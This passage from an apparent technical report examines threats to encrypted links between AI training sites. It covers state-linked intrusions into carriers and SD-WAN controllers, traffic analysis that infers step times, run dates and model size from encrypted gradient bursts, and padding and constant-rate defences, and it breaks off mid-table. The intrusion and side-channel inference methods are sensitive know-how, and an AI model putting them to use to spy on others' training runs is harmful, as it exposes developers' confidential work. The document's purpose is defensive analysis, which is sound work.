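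A wavelength does not pass through packet routers, so the router functions in the joint advisory do not apply to it directly. An intruder would instead need access to the carrier's optical management system, and could then take down all eight wavelengths at once, even if they were on different fibers.

The carrier virtual network poses the greatest risk to a customer that does not encrypt. The carrier separates customers by configuration alone, so an intruder who changes a customer's configuration can get inside that customer's private network. If the customer encrypts at its own sites, the intruder sees ciphertext, as they would on an internet tunnel.

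Some customers also pay the carrier to run the encryption. The carrier then manages the router at the customer's site, which may encrypt and decrypt the traffic. An intruder who controls that router can read the gradients before it encrypts them. According to the NSA advisory, the hackers target this type of router and also use connections between carriers and customers to get into other networks. A customer can block much of this access with its own encryptor that accepts only authenticated tunnel traffic.

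### Volt Typhoon and network-management systems

Volt Typhoon is another hacking group that US agencies link to the Chinese state. Its targets could provide intelligence, but US officials also worry that an adversary could use such access to shut off power or cut off ports during a conflict (McLaughlin, 2026, *A breakthrough for the group on the trail of Chinese hackers*).

Volt Typhoon has often attacked systems that manage many devices from one place. In August 2024, security researchers at the US carrier Lumen attributed attacks on Versa Director to the group. Internet providers use this software to manage customers' networks. ITPro's *Volt Typhoon is wreaking havoc again* reports that the hackers used a flaw in the software to get into four US internet providers.

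In October 2026, Lumen published a much larger investigation describing a relay network, which the researchers call Silent Train, that hides where the group's attacks come from. According to Help Net Security's *Volt Typhoon targeted enterprise control planes via ever-changing “Silent Train” relay network* (2026), each connection starts at a rented server outside the United States. It passes through hacked devices abroad, such as home routers, and then through at least one in the United States before reaching the victim. Some connections had as many as six hops.

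CISA and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had issued a general warning about such networks in April (Jamison, 2026, *CISA, UK NCSC Warn of China-Linked Covert Cyber Networks in New Advisory*). Blocking known relays does little against Silent Train because the hackers can build a new chain of relays in less than two minutes (The Vanguard USA, 2026). A session lasts about four hours on average.

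Lumen's researchers linked the network to four confirmed zero-days (flaws exploited before the manufacturer has released an update) and a probable fifth. Two of the four, in addition to the Versa flaw, were in products for SD-WAN (software-defined wide area networking), which lets a company manage the tunnels between all its sites from a central controller. Installing updates promptly would have stopped many of the intrusions in the joint advisory, but it cannot stop attacks that use zero-days.

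The most serious finding for encrypted links is that intruders can copy the keys. Help Net Security reports that Cisco researchers found a group inside Cisco's SD-WAN controllers. The group, whose infrastructure overlaps considerably with Silent Train's, installed software that copies the keys protecting traffic between sites. An intruder with those keys and a copy of the encrypted packets could read the traffic. They would need to steal new keys each time the keys changed, but the software also gives them lasting access to the controller.

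Nobody has reported that the hackers decrypted traffic between two sites this way. But the finding shows that a strong cipher offers little protection if the central controller that distributes the keys is easy to reach from the internet. Two encryptors that agree on keys directly through IKE don't need such a controller, although hackers could still attack the systems that manage them.

Lumen found Silent Train by watching traffic cross its backbone. The hackers often connected the relays over SSH, which encrypts the contents of traffic, but Lumen's lead researcher told McLaughlin that his team eventually found a "reproducible network pattern". The researchers probably relied largely on metadata, so their discovery also shows what a carrier can infer from encrypted connections.

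The lead researcher cautioned that the findings are not "a complete census of Volt Typhoon activity", according to The Vanguard USA. Lumen has notified hundreds of victims. Its researchers could not always tell whether the hackers had used a known flaw or a new one.

In 2024 China's embassy in Washington described Volt Typhoon as a gang of cybercriminals with no state sponsor, according to Claims Journal's *Chinese Hackers Exploited Bug to Compromise Internet Companies, Cybersecurity Firm Says* (2024). The embassy also accused US intelligence agencies of working with security companies to exaggerate the threat. Outsiders cannot check all the evidence linking the group to China, but its choice of targets fits espionage or preparation for a conflict better than ordinary crime. The group typically went after one to five victims per session and focused on Hawaii, California and Texas, which have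 major military bases.

### Chinese carriers' equipment in US data centers

Between 2019 and 2022, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) denied or revoked licenses for China Telecom, China Mobile and China Unicom to provide telecom services, but it did not make them remove their equipment. In August 2026, the US House of Representatives' Select Committee on China published *Stranger Pings*, an investigation of what remained.

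ComplexDiscovery's *Beijing contests House Salt Typhoon report as Congress weighs a wider cleanup* reports that China Telecom's US subsidiary still had equipment at 10 active locations in seven metropolitan areas, China Mobile's subsidiary had entries for 27 facilities, and China Unicom had equipment in about 10 data centers. Much of the evidence comes from the companies' own records, which the House committee obtained by subpoena.

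The committee also looked for connections to Salt Typhoon and found China Mobile International's network on paths to the hackers' servers at least 192 times in routing data from four days in September 2024. The committee does not allege that the company's US employees knew about the campaign, and it does not consider the routing evidence definitive (Constantin, 2026, *Chinese carriers never left US networks, House report says*). Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, and outside experts verified parts of the analysis.

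Li Yan, who works at a Chinese state-run research institute, objected that the committee had not shown a causal link between the carriers' equipment and Salt Typhoon. This is a fair criticism of the routing evidence, because a large international network appears on paths to many servers, but it does not refute the finding that the equipment is still there. China's embassy said the US was overstretching the concept of national security. The Foreign Ministry had already dismissed the allied findings on Salt Typhoon as disinformation in September 2025.

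The committee counted 108,891 events between January 2018 and May 2025, or about 40 a day, in which networks associated with China or Hong Kong announced US internet addresses without authorization. Such an announcement can divert traffic from its proper route. The committee accepts that some events may have resulted from configuration errors or poor management.

If training sites are linked by a tunnel over the public internet, a false route announcement could divert the tunnel's traffic and let someone record its outer headers or discard its packets. A wavelength or dark fiber with private addresses has no public route to divert. Having equipment in the same building as a customer's link does not by itself give a carrier access to that link, though it could give the carrier's technicians a reason to be in the building.

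The committee wants Congress to give regulators the power to remove such equipment and to require logging until the equipment is gone. Removing it would probably take years. In an existing program to replace Huawei and ZTE equipment, recipients had certified by June 2026 that work was complete for only 53 of 126 top-priority applications.

### The warning that CISA withheld

In November 2026, Gallagher reported that CISA had kept a warning about US telecom networks from the public for four years. A CISA-commissioned report from June 2022 found "major structural vulnerabilities" and concluded that attackers anywhere in the world could readily compromise US networks. The report became available through a lawsuit.

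Senator Ron Wyden argued that publishing the report earlier would have given Congress time to require security standards and prevent the Salt Typhoon hacks. Standards might have helped, but the hackers had started before the report existed, since the joint advisory dates their activity to at least 2021. One weakness the report described was in SS7, a system phone companies use to set up calls and exchange information about phones. Two former officials told Gallagher that the hackers did not use SS7 to get into US carriers' networks, although one said they used it for some early reconnaissance.

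SS7 has little to do with data links between training sites. The report matters more to the sites' operators as evidence that a government may know about weaknesses in carriers' networks for years without telling the carriers' customers.

### Have these groups targeted links between AI training sites?

The joint advisory, the House report and the accounts of Lumen's investigation describe no case in which Salt Typhoon or Volt Typhoon targeted a link between AI training sites, and none of them names an AI developer's training site as a victim.

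The nearest case is a report that hackers had targeted US Energy Department facilities over the past year. According to The Vanguard USA, the claim came from two anonymous sources who spoke to Nextgov. The department owns Sandia, Lawrence Livermore and Los Alamos, the three laboratories that have trained a model together over encrypted tunnels, but the sources did not name those laboratories or mention their training work.

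The lack of a known case is only weak evidence that these groups are not interested. The hackers delete logs, and a carrier that finds an intruder may not be able to tell which customers' traffic the intruder copied. Large training runs across distant sites are also new, and much of the evidence about Salt Typhoon comes from before Microsoft announced its Fairwater network. The groups have shown they can get into the carriers and management systems that links between such sites may depend on.

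## What can an observer infer about a training run from encrypted traffic?

The best evidence comes from inside a data center. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reconstructed training runs from records of which machines sent data to each other, when, and how much. Researchers at the Chinese University of Hong Kong and Huawei's cloud business built the software to help a cloud provider find out why training runs were slow. Customers rent the machines and keep their settings private, so the provider's engineers cannot see how many jobs are running or how each job divides its work.

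Someone watching an encrypted link between two sites has much the same problem, but with far less data.

### How LLMPrism reconstructs a run

The provider's switches copy parts of the packets they forward and send the copies to a storage server. The resulting flow records also show which switches each flow crossed.

The software first works out which GPUs belong to the same job. GPUs in different jobs don't need to communicate, so it puts any two that exchange data into one group. This misses connections inside a single machine, because that traffic never reaches a switch, so the software also uses the provider's map of the hardware to merge groups that occupy exactly the same machines. It found 19 jobs in one minute of records covering 2,880 GPUs, and the team checked these with the internal users running them.

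The software then works out whether each pair of GPUs is using pipeline or data parallelism. It first divides the traffic into training steps by looking for sudden changes in the gaps between flows, since these gaps are much shorter within a step than between steps. Pipeline transfers between two GPUs are all the same size, while a data-parallel exchange is so large that it usually breaks up into flows of several sizes. The software therefore counts the different flow sizes in each step and finds the most common count across steps. If that count is one, it labels the pair as pipeline, and otherwise as data-parallel.

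This rule mislabels some data-parallel pairs. The software corrects these errors by inferring that if GPUs A and B share gradients, and so do B and C, then A and C must belong to the same data-parallel group. In five jobs with 1,024 GPUs each, the software used one minute of records to label 96% of pairs correctly without this correction and 100% with it.

Finally, the software builds a timeline for each GPU. Every step ends with a data-parallel exchange, so the software uses the end of that exchange to separate steps. It treats the gaps between communications as computation. The team compared one timeline, from a job with 1,024 GPUs, with measurements from a profiler running inside the job and found an error within 0.3%.

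These results are strong, but they come from one company's platform and only from the few jobs whose settings the team was allowed to know. The platform was built to train language models, so the tests did not show whether the software could tell training from other work.

### What does an outside observer lack?

LLMPrism needs an address for every GPU. IPsec tunnels hide those addresses, so a carrier's flow records for the two-site example would show eight tunnels between two encryptors instead of tens of thousands of GPUs. The observer also has no map of the hardware, and most of the traffic that Jiang and colleagues analyzed would never leave the building.

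The timeline method needs much less information. A sudden change in the gaps between packets would be easy to find on a link that is almost silent for 15 seconds and then full for 5. One hour of traffic contains 180 of these 20-second steps, so an observer who can time the first and last bursts to within 0.1 seconds can calculate the average step length to within about a millisecond.

An observer could also apply the grouping method to sites instead of GPUs. If the links from site A to B and from B to C carry bursts with the same period and pause at the same times, the three sites are probably working on one run. The observer might also be able to infer the type of parallelism, since a pipeline split usually uses the link far more often than data parallelism does. But a tunnel mixes many flows together, so LLMPrism's method of counting flow sizes would not work on it without changes.

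None of this works for someone tapping a fiber whose optical equipment encrypts the whole payload.

### Can traffic reveal the type of model?

Several experiments have tried to identify models from federated learning traffic. In federated learning, devices train on their own data and a central server combines their updates after each round, an arrangement similar to the one at the three US nuclear weapons laboratories.

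In *Fingerprinting Deep Learning Models via Network Traffic Patterns in Federated Learning*, Shuvo and Hossain (2025) simulated the server and all devices on a single PC. They compared convolutional networks, which mostly process images, with recurrent networks, which process sequences such as sensor readings.

*FLARE* (Shuvo, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison over encrypted Wi-Fi. A Windows laptop, a MacBook and a small Nvidia computer trained the models while the observer recorded packets at the access point.

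*FLINT* (Shuvo, Ashik and Hossain, 2026) moved to a 5G network, where an outsider cannot see individual packets. But the base station broadcasts unencrypted messages that schedule each device's transmissions, and the team used these to estimate how much data each device exchanged. They also added transformers, the type of model behind today's large language models.

| Study | Connection | Model types | Result |
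|---|---|---|---|
| Shuvo and Hossain | Inside one PC | 2 | 95.65% to 100% of 23 test recordings identified correctly |
| Shuvo and colleagues, Wi-Fi | Encrypted Wi-Fi, three devices | 2 | F1 of 0.98 to 0.99 for familiar models, 0.88 to 0.91 with unfamiliar ones |
| Shuvo and colleagues, 5G | 5G, three devices | 3 | Average F1 of 0.93 for familiar types |

The F1 score combines how often the classifier's labels are right with the share of real cases it finds. A perfect classifier scores 1.

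The high accuracies come from small tests. The lowest score in the single-PC study reflects one error in 23 recordings, after the classifier had trained on only 16. Shuvo and Hossain acknowledge that their method probably learned patterns specific to this small dataset. They also trained the convolutional networks on images and the recurrent ones on a record of sunspots, so the classifier may partly have learned to distinguish the tasks rather than the types of network. The Wi-Fi study has the same weakness, though it used more datasets.

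In the 5G study, Shuvo and colleagues also gave the classifier traffic from none of the three model types. It misclassified 88.9% of this traffic as one of them. An observer who does not already know that a device is training a model would therefore get many false identifications.

The results are weak evidence about links between large training sites for several other reasons:

- The observer could separate each device's traffic. In the Wi-Fi study, Shuvo and colleagues assumed that every device had a fixed, visible hardware address and trained only one model at a time. A tunnel combines the traffic of thousands of machines.
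- The models were tiny. When the 5G team tested a defense, the updates fitted into 10 MB or less after compression, so a 2 TB gradient exchange is at least 200,000 times as large.
- The classifiers learned from labeled recordings made on the same equipment. An outsider would find it very hard to collect labeled recordings of trillion-parameter runs.
- The answer would have little value. Anyone watching a very large language-model run would guess that it was a transformer without recording a single packet.

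More generally, the experiments suggest that encryption does not hide the alternation between computation and communication, even when the observer has only a few minutes of incomplete data. In the 5G study, simple totals and averages gave an F1 of 0.83, compared with 0.93 for a method that also tracked the rhythm of the rounds and filled in missing records.

### How many parameters does a 2 TB burst imply?

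Suppose an observer knows nothing about two sites except the traffic between them. Every 20 seconds, each site sends the other about 2 TB and then sends almost nothing until the next burst. The observer guesses that the sites are exchanging gradients and wants to know how large the model is.

Let *V* be the volume of one burst in one direction and *b* the number of bytes that cross the link for each parameter. The number of parameters is then:

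*N* = *V* ÷ *b*

The observer can measure *V* quite accurately, since headers add only about 1% to packets of 9,000 bytes. The number of bytes per parameter, *b*, depends on the software and does not appear in the traffic. A reasonable guess of two gives the correct answer of one trillion parameters, but several other models could produce the same burst.

| What crosses the link in each step | Bytes per parameter | Parameters implied by 2 TB |
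|---|---|---|
| Gradients at 4 bytes each | 4 | 0.5 trillion |
| Gradients and parameters at 2 bytes each | 3 | 0.67 trillion |
| Gradients at 2 bytes each | 2 | 1 trillion |
| Gradients at 1 byte each | 1 | 2 trillion |
| Gradients compressed to 4 bits each | 0.5 | 4 trillion |

The second row applies when each site stores half of the model's parameters and fetches the other half from the other site. If it fetches that half once for the forward pass and again for the backward pass, the parameters account for 2 of the 3 bytes and the gradients for 1.

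The estimates in the table differ by a factor of eight, and some training methods would widen the range further. If the software sends only the largest gradients, the model could be several times larger than the table suggests. The calculation also counts only the parameters that the run is adjusting. If a developer freezes most of a model, the run sends gradients only for the rest. For a mixture-of-experts model, the estimate includes every expert, so it is a poor guide to how much computation the model does for each token.

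Overlap between computation and communication makes the bursts harder to recognize. In the earlier example, each site sends 100 bursts of 20 GB over 10 seconds, and then the link is quiet for 5 seconds. The observer can still add up the traffic between two quiet periods and get 2 TB. Precise packet timing might reveal the 100 separate bursts, which would suggest 100 layers of 10 billion parameters each. That guess would be wrong if the software combined several layers in one transfer.

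If the exchange filled the whole step, there would be no quiet periods to show where one step ended and the next began, and the observer would know only the average rate. A steady 1.1 Tbps could come from a site that sends 2 TB every 15 seconds or one that sends 4 TB every 30 seconds.

Other traffic on the link can also mislead the observer. A 14 TB checkpoint sent during the quiet periods brings the total for three steps to 20 TB. An observer who divided this by three would get 6.7 TB per step and estimate 3.3 trillion parameters. Watching for longer would correct the mistake, because most bursts would still be 2 TB and the observer could use the most common size. Steady background traffic of 0.2 Tbps would add 0.5 TB to every 20-second cycle, but the observer can measure it between gradient bursts and subtract it. Two training runs with similar step lengths would be much harder to separate.

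The time between bursts may not be the length of a training step either. With low-communication training, a run with 20-second steps could produce a burst only every half hour.

### What else might the traffic show?

An observer can infer the dates of a run more easily than the size of the model. A regular traffic rhythm that appears one day and continues for three months probably marks the main part of a training run. If large transfers in one direction then replace it, the developer may have moved on to reinforcement learning. The rhythm could also stop because the developer has moved the whole run to one site.

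A pause in the regular traffic may indicate a fault, especially if a transfer the size of a checkpoint comes just before training resumes. Jiang and colleagues treat a step as abnormal if it takes more than three standard deviations longer than average, and an outsider could apply the same test. The test would show that something had slowed the run but would not identify the cause. A sustained change in step length might also mean that the developer had changed the batch size or replaced some of the chips.

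The frequency of interruptions could give a rough estimate of how many chips a run uses. At the failure rate that Salpekar and colleagues estimated, a run on 50,000 GPUs would have a failure about every 36 minutes. This estimate could easily be wrong, because failure rates differ between types of hardware and a failure may not stop the whole run. The traffic offers no better way to count the chips, since 15 seconds of computation could come from many slow chips or fewer fast ones. Satellite images and permits may give a better estimate.

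A new site can show up as a new link with the same traffic timing, and it can also change the traffic on existing links. In one common method, sites pass gradients around a ring, and each of *k* sites sends 2(*k* − 1)/*k* times the size of the full set of gradients. Going from two sites to three raises this multiplier from 1 to 4/3, so each site would send about 2.7 TB per step instead of 2 TB. An observer who could not see the new link might conclude that the model had grown by a third.

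### Can network observation distinguish training from other work?

Researchers who study how countries could verify agreements on AI have considered what an inspector could infer from encrypted traffic. If two countries agreed to limit large training runs, each would want to check that the other was not secretly conducting one in its data centers, without learning the other's commercial or military secrets.

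In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues propose network taps as one way to check what a data center is doing. The taps, inspected beforehand by both sides, would record a random sample of the data passing between chips, and trusted computers would compare it with what the data center claimed to be doing. They write that the taps would be useful only if the data was unencrypted or the inspectors had the key. Even with readable data, they consider checking that a cluster ran only the declared work an unsolved research problem.

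Learning about a training run from its traffic is harder farther from the chips. Baker and colleagues note that more distant taps capture a smaller share of the communication, and suggest using these taps to support other checks. A tap on a link between sites is farther from the chips than any they describe in detail.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a tap on a data center's connections to the outside world. Traffic at the outermost router is encrypted, so the tap would normally sit further in, after decryption. It would compute a hash, a short code that depends on the exact contents, for all data entering or leaving. Inspectors would keep the hashes and could later demand the matching data, which a secure facility would examine without showing it to them.

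This design relies for assurance on contents that the data center must be able to produce on request. It treats packet timing as a possible channel for smuggling information and tries to remove that channel. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that a tap at this point would make it harder to send out the results of secret work inside the data center, but would not directly prevent the work.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider it "likely difficult" to classify a data center's work from outside measurements such as power use. They think it could become feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the code, which would give them correctly labeled examples to learn from. The federated-learning classifiers also relied on labeled examples.

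They are more hopeful about limiting how much data can enter or leave a group of chips. For instance, a group of 128 chips could have fast internal connections and a slow connection to the outside. The slow connection would be enough for the text that a finished model reads and writes, but not for the gradients of a distributed training run.

Traffic volume helps an outside observer distinguish training from serving a model to users. In the two-site example, each site sends an average of 0.8 Tbps, or 100 GB per second. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that sending a model's answers to users one token at a time adds about 200 bytes of overhead to each token. A service would have to send roughly 500 million tokens per second to produce as much traffic. To match the training run's pattern, it would also have to stop sending for 15 seconds in every 20, which would make no sense for a service with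 many users.

Text generation is therefore an unlikely explanation for this traffic, but other work could produce large flows between data centers. Backups are usually irregular and mostly go in one direction. A scientific simulation split between two sites could be harder to rule out, because the sites might exchange results in both directions at regular intervals. The observer would need other evidence, such as knowing that an AI developer owns both buildings.

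The pessimistic conclusions of the verification research apply only partly to spying. Inspectors need a method that works even when a government tries to deceive them, whereas a spy may be watching a company that has done nothing to disguise its traffic. The spy can also accept a guess that is probably right. But an inspector who finds no sign of training on a link cannot conclude that none is taking place, since a run that fits inside one site sends no gradients over the link.

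### How well supported is each inference?

In this table, "demonstrated" means an experiment produced the result in the setting named in the first column. "Plausible" means the inference follows from how training software communicates, but none of the experiments above tested it on an encrypted link between sites. "Unsupported" means the traffic provides no sound basis for the inference.

| Inference | Grade | Main reason for the grade |
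|---|---|---|
| Jobs, parallelism and step times inside a cluster | Demonstrated | Jiang and colleagues checked them against known jobs, using an address for every GPU |
| Broad type of a small model on a wireless device | Demonstrated, in small tests | The classifiers worked on familiar models but often failed on unknown traffic |
| Time between exchanges on a link between sites | Plausible, with strong support | It needs only the timing of the traffic, if quiet periods remain |
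| Start, end and long interruptions of a run | Plausible | A change of rhythm is easy to see but can have other causes |
| Addition of a site | Plausible | The observer needs to see the new link or a matching rhythm |
| Training rather than other work | Plausible | Regular, equal two-way bursts fit training well but not uniquely |
| Number of trained parameters | Plausible within roughly a factor of eight | The bytes sent per parameter are unknown, and partial exchanges widen the range |
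| Number of chips | Unsupported from traffic alone | Failure rates and chip speeds vary too much |
| Training data, detailed design and abilities of the model | Unsupported | Models that differ in all three can produce the same traffic |
| Model weights | Unsupported | Packet sizes and times do not contain the values |

An observer cannot recover the model's weights by traffic analysis. An exchange of one trillion 2-byte numbers takes up 2 TB whatever those numbers are. If the sites send only gradients above a certain size, the volume changes from step to step and shows roughly how many gradients were large enough to send. That might give a faint indication of how training is progressing, but it would not reveal the value of any parameter. Someone who wants the weights has to break the encryption, steal the keys or get into one of the sites.

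## What do padding and constant-rate traffic hide, and what do they cost?

An observer draws inferences about a training run from the sizes and timing of its packets. An operator can hide both by sending packets of one size at a steady rate, whether or not the sites have data to exchange. To do this, the operator adds extra bytes to packets (padding) and fills the gaps between real packets with dummy ones (chaff). The encryptor encrypts the padding and chaff along with the data, so an observer cannot tell them apart.

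Encrypting a whole constant-rate payload at the optical layer has the same effect as padding against someone tapping the fiber, and it uses no extra capacity. Padding matters more where MACsec or IPsec is the outermost encryption, or where an intruder in the carrier's equipment could see individual packets.

### Padding in ordinary ESP

An encryptor that uses ordinary ESP can pad each packet to a fixed size and send packets that contain only padding. Each tunnel packet holds at most one original packet, so small packets waste a lot of space. Hopps calculates in *RFC 9347* that if the tunnel packets are 1,500 bytes and the originals are all 40 bytes, only 2.6% of a 10 Gbps Ethernet link's capacity carries original packets.

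Original packets of 1,500 bytes also cut usable capacity, to 49%, because the encryptor has to split each one in two to make room for its headers and then pad both pieces to full size.

Training traffic suits this method better than most traffic does, because nearly all the packets in a gradient exchange can be the same size. If the servers send 8,942-byte packets through a tunnel that uses 9,000-byte packets, 98.9% of the capacity carries original packets. If they send 9,000-byte packets, the share drops to 49.8%. An operator who plans to pad should therefore first reduce the servers' packet size by about 60 bytes.

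### How IP-TFS packs and splits packets

IP-TFS, the method in RFC 9347, avoids most of this waste by treating the original packets as one continuous stream and cutting it into pieces of equal size. Hopps gives an example with five packets of 750, 750, 60, 240 and 3,000 bytes and a tunnel whose packets each have room for 1,400 bytes of data:

1. The first tunnel packet carries the first 750-byte packet and 650 bytes of the second.
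2. The next carries the remaining 100 bytes, the 60-byte and 240-byte packets, and the first 1,000 bytes of the large one.
3. Another 1,400 bytes of the large packet fill the third.
4. The fourth carries the last 600 bytes and 800 bytes of padding, because no more data is waiting.

Each tunnel packet also contains an encrypted number that gives the distance to the start of the next original packet. The receiver uses this number to resume reading the original packets if the network loses a tunnel packet. The loss can still damage several original packets, since one tunnel packet may hold parts of many.

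The operator chooses a packet size and a total rate, and the encryptor divides the rate by the packet size to get the number of packets per second. If it has no data ready when a packet is due, it can send a packet of padding, even between two pieces of the same original packet.

Packing also makes IP-TFS efficient. With 9,000-byte tunnel packets, 98.9% of the link's capacity is available for original packets of any size, compared with 93.8% for 1,500-byte tunnel packets. These figures are for a link that always has data to send, so they don't count the chaff that fills a quiet link.

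Linux support is incomplete. According to strongSwan, the Linux kernel has supported packing and splitting packets since version 6.14, but it does not yet send at a constant rate, and it does not pad small packets. An operator who turns on strongSwan's "iptfs" mode therefore gets neither of the features that hide traffic patterns, and cannot combine that mode with the older ESP padding. For now, the older padding hides packet sizes better on Linux. strongSwan gives no speed for either option.

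### Privacy protection for Ethernet

IEEE 802.1AEdk-2023, an amendment to the MACsec standard, does much the same for Ethernet. It adds a privacy function above MACsec that puts each original frame, including its hardware addresses, inside a new frame addressed from one privacy device to the other. MACsec then encrypts the new frame's contents, so someone tapping the link sees only the outer addresses and cannot tell which machines behind the two devices are communicating.

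*MAC Privacy Protection Overview* (Fedyk and Seaman, 2022) describes two ways to send these frames. A privacy frame hides the original addresses and can include some padding, but it goes out as soon as there is data to send, so its timing stays visible. A privacy channel sends fixed-size frames at regular intervals, packing and splitting the original frames to fit. The two training sites would need the privacy channel, because someone tapping the link could still see the 20-second rhythm of privacy frames.

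The sender can choose between the two methods, or leave traffic unprotected, according to each frame's priority. IEEE 802.1's draft *MAC Privacy protection in Systems* (2020) warns that selective protection can reveal the characteristics of the protected traffic, and it allows at most two privacy channels. If an operator protected gradients but not monitoring data, an observer might notice from the monitoring data when the run stalled.

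The draft also covers links that an operator combines into one connection, such as the eight 400 Gbps links in the two-site example. Each link can have its own privacy channel, so an observer does not see traffic shift from one link to another. Protection normally reaches only the next device, as with MACsec, but encryptors at the edge of a carrier's Ethernet network can extend it across that network.

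Fedyk and Seaman intend the method for sensitive users who face "highly motivated adversaries with considerable resources", mostly on fixed links with guaranteed bandwidth. That description fits a dedicated training link well.

Products that implement the standard may be hard to find. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *MAC Privacy Linux Kernel Module* describes a project to add the method to Linux, along with tools to generate and inspect test traffic. The laboratory says there is no open-source MAC Privacy data to analyze, which suggests that open implementations are at an early stage. The project description gives no speed or completion date.

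### What did the ditto test show?

The ditto system of Meier and colleagues pads packets to a repeating pattern of several sizes, which needs less padding than a single size when the original packets vary. The operator bases the pattern on how common each size is. For example, if a quarter of the packets are 500 bytes, a quarter are 1,000 bytes and half are 1,500 bytes, a suitable pattern is 500, 1,000, 1,500, 1,500.

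For each position in the pattern, the switch keeps one queue of real packets and another that always contains chaff. When a position comes up, it sends a real packet if one is waiting and chaff otherwise. An 800-byte packet waits for the next 1,000-byte position and gets 200 bytes of padding. The switch drops real packets if too many arrive, because sending them would break the pattern.

The team tested ditto on two programmable switches joined by a 100 Gbps link. The link always carried 100 Gbps in total, and the team measured how much real traffic got through. Almost all of it did up to these rates:

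- 60 Gbps for recorded internet traffic
- 70 Gbps for packets with an even spread of sizes
- 90 Gbps for packets of a single size

The team ran applications such as web browsing and voice calls on top of this traffic, and they worked normally up to total loads of 70 to 80 Gbps. The team also used a neural network to identify which of up to nine websites someone had visited. It did well on unprotected traffic but no better than guessing on ditto's. The team ran that test at only 500 Mbps to be able to record the traffic.

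Gradient traffic is closest to the single-size case, where ditto performs best. Meier and colleagues consider 70 Gbps enough because most private long-distance networks use less than 60% of their capacity, but the two-site link uses all of its capacity for 5 seconds in every 20. If the 90% limit also applied to faster links, the operator would have to keep the exchange to 2.88 Tbps. The exchange would then take about 5.6 seconds instead of 5, and each step would take about 20.6 seconds instead of 20.

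### NetShaper limits the leak

*NetShaper* (Sabzi, Vora and colleagues, 2023) accepts that sending at a constant rate is the most secure option, but aims to avoid the overhead this creates for bursty traffic. Its system collects outgoing data in a queue. At regular intervals, it measures the queue, adds a random number to the measurement and sends the resulting number of bytes. If this total is higher than the amount of waiting data, the system adds dummy bytes to make up the difference, and if it is lower, some data waits for a later interval.

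The random number provides differential privacy, a mathematical limit on what an observer can learn. Take two streams of data that differ by no more than a chosen amount, Δ, over a chosen period. For any set of traffic patterns *R* that an observer might see:

P(*R* from stream 1) ≤ *e*^ε × P(*R* from stream 2) + δ

Here ε limits the leak, and δ is a small allowance for cases in which that limit fails. When ε is 1, any pattern is at most about 2.7 times as likely with one stream as with the other, apart from δ.

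The leak accumulates over time. In one of the team's settings, ε is 1 for the first 5 seconds of a video, 8.9 after five minutes and 38.8 after an hour. At 8.9, the guarantee allows a traffic pattern to be about 7,500 times as likely with one stream as with the other. Training runs last for months, so the formal guarantee would be very weak by the end.

A training run would also need a huge amount of noise. For a single measurement, the typical size of the random number is:

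σ = Δ × √(2 ln(1.25 ÷ δ)) ÷ ε

If δ is one in a million and ε is 1, the noise's standard deviation σ is about 5.3 times Δ. To hide whether a 2 TB gradient exchange took place, Δ has to be at least 2 TB, so σ would be at least about 10.6 TB. The two-site link can carry only 8 TB in a 20-second step. Filling the link would add less traffic than noise on that scale, and would reveal less.

NetShaper works better when many people's traffic shares a tunnel, because the same noise then protects all of them. Sabzi and colleagues also found that weak noise can defeat current attacks. They trained two classifiers to recognize 40 videos from protected traffic, and the better one failed at values of ε (higher means less noise) up to 1,000. They acknowledge that even 200 is too high for a meaningful formal guarantee.

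Relying on current attacks staying weak would be risky. The team's classifier identified over 99% of a set of 100 unprotected videos, while the best earlier classifier the team tested identified about 1%. The test equipment ran at 10 Gbps, and the two-site link is 320 times faster.

### Securitas misleads classifiers

*Defending against Traffic Analysis Attacks with Flexible In-Network Obfuscation* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents Securitas, a system that tries to mislead the classifier an observer uses to analyze traffic. A neural network learns which packets to split and where to insert small fake ones, so that the classifier makes mistakes while the extra traffic stays low. Because the attacker's real classifier is unknown, the researchers train the network against a substitute and also reward changes that make the traffic look less like the original.

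With Securitas, the share of website visits that one classifier recognized fell from 99.4% to 3.5%, with 3.3% extra traffic. Securitas was less effective at hiding the type of application. Three classifiers' accuracy fell from 73–80% to 17–38%, with 6.2% extra traffic. On a 100 Gbps link, Securitas carried 95.7 Gbps of real traffic, compared with 72.1 Gbps for the ditto system in the Securitas team's own test.

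These results do not carry over to a training link. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that Securitas does not cover bursts of traffic, which are what reveal a training step. Adding 3.3% chaff to a 5-second exchange would fill only about 0.17 seconds of the 15-second gap that follows. Filling the whole gap would take three times as much chaff as data.

Securitas also sends its fake packets through a proxy that many people use, and internet routers beyond the proxy discard them. A private tunnel between two sites doesn't have those other users, or routers that would discard the fake packets.

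An attacker could also retrain a classifier on the altered traffic. Xie and colleagues argue that this would take too much computing power because the defender's settings are secret. That argument is weaker than a proof, and an intelligence agency might have a lot of computing power.

| Method | Guarantee against an observer of the tunnel | Extra traffic | Fastest test in these works |
|---|---|---|---|
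| IP-TFS at a fixed rate | Packet sizes and times do not depend on the data | Fills all the unused tunnel capacity | No speed given |
| IEEE privacy channel | Frame sizes and times do not depend on the data | Fills all the unused channel capacity | No speed given |
| ditto | Packet sizes and times do not depend on the data, if the switches work correctly | Fills all the unused link capacity | 100 Gbps link |
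| NetShaper | A limit on the leak that weakens over time | Depends on the noise | 10 Gbps link |
| Securitas | None, but lower accuracy for the classifiers tested | 3% to 6% in tests | 100 Gbps link |

Only the methods that fill the link would reliably hide a training rhythm this strong. The fastest tests used a single 100 Gbps link. The two-site example has 32 times that capacity, so an operator would need many devices of that speed in parallel, or faster ones.

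### What would padding cost the two-site run?

If the two sites keep their 3.2 Tbps link full, it carries 64 terabits each way in every 20-second step. Gradients account for 16 of those terabits, and the other 48, or 75%, are chaff. Each site sends about 34.6 petabytes a day instead of 8.6. The step takes almost exactly as long as before, because the sites send chaff only when the link would otherwise be idle.

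The operator could choose a lower constant rate, but without overlap the chips would wait longer for each exchange. At *r* terabits per second, the step takes 15 + 16 ÷ *r* seconds. At 0.8 Tbps, that is 35 seconds, and 43% of the traffic is still chaff because the link has to stay full while the chips compute.

Overlap changes the result completely:

| When the exchange happens | Constant rate each way | Step length | Share of chaff |
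|---|---|---|---|
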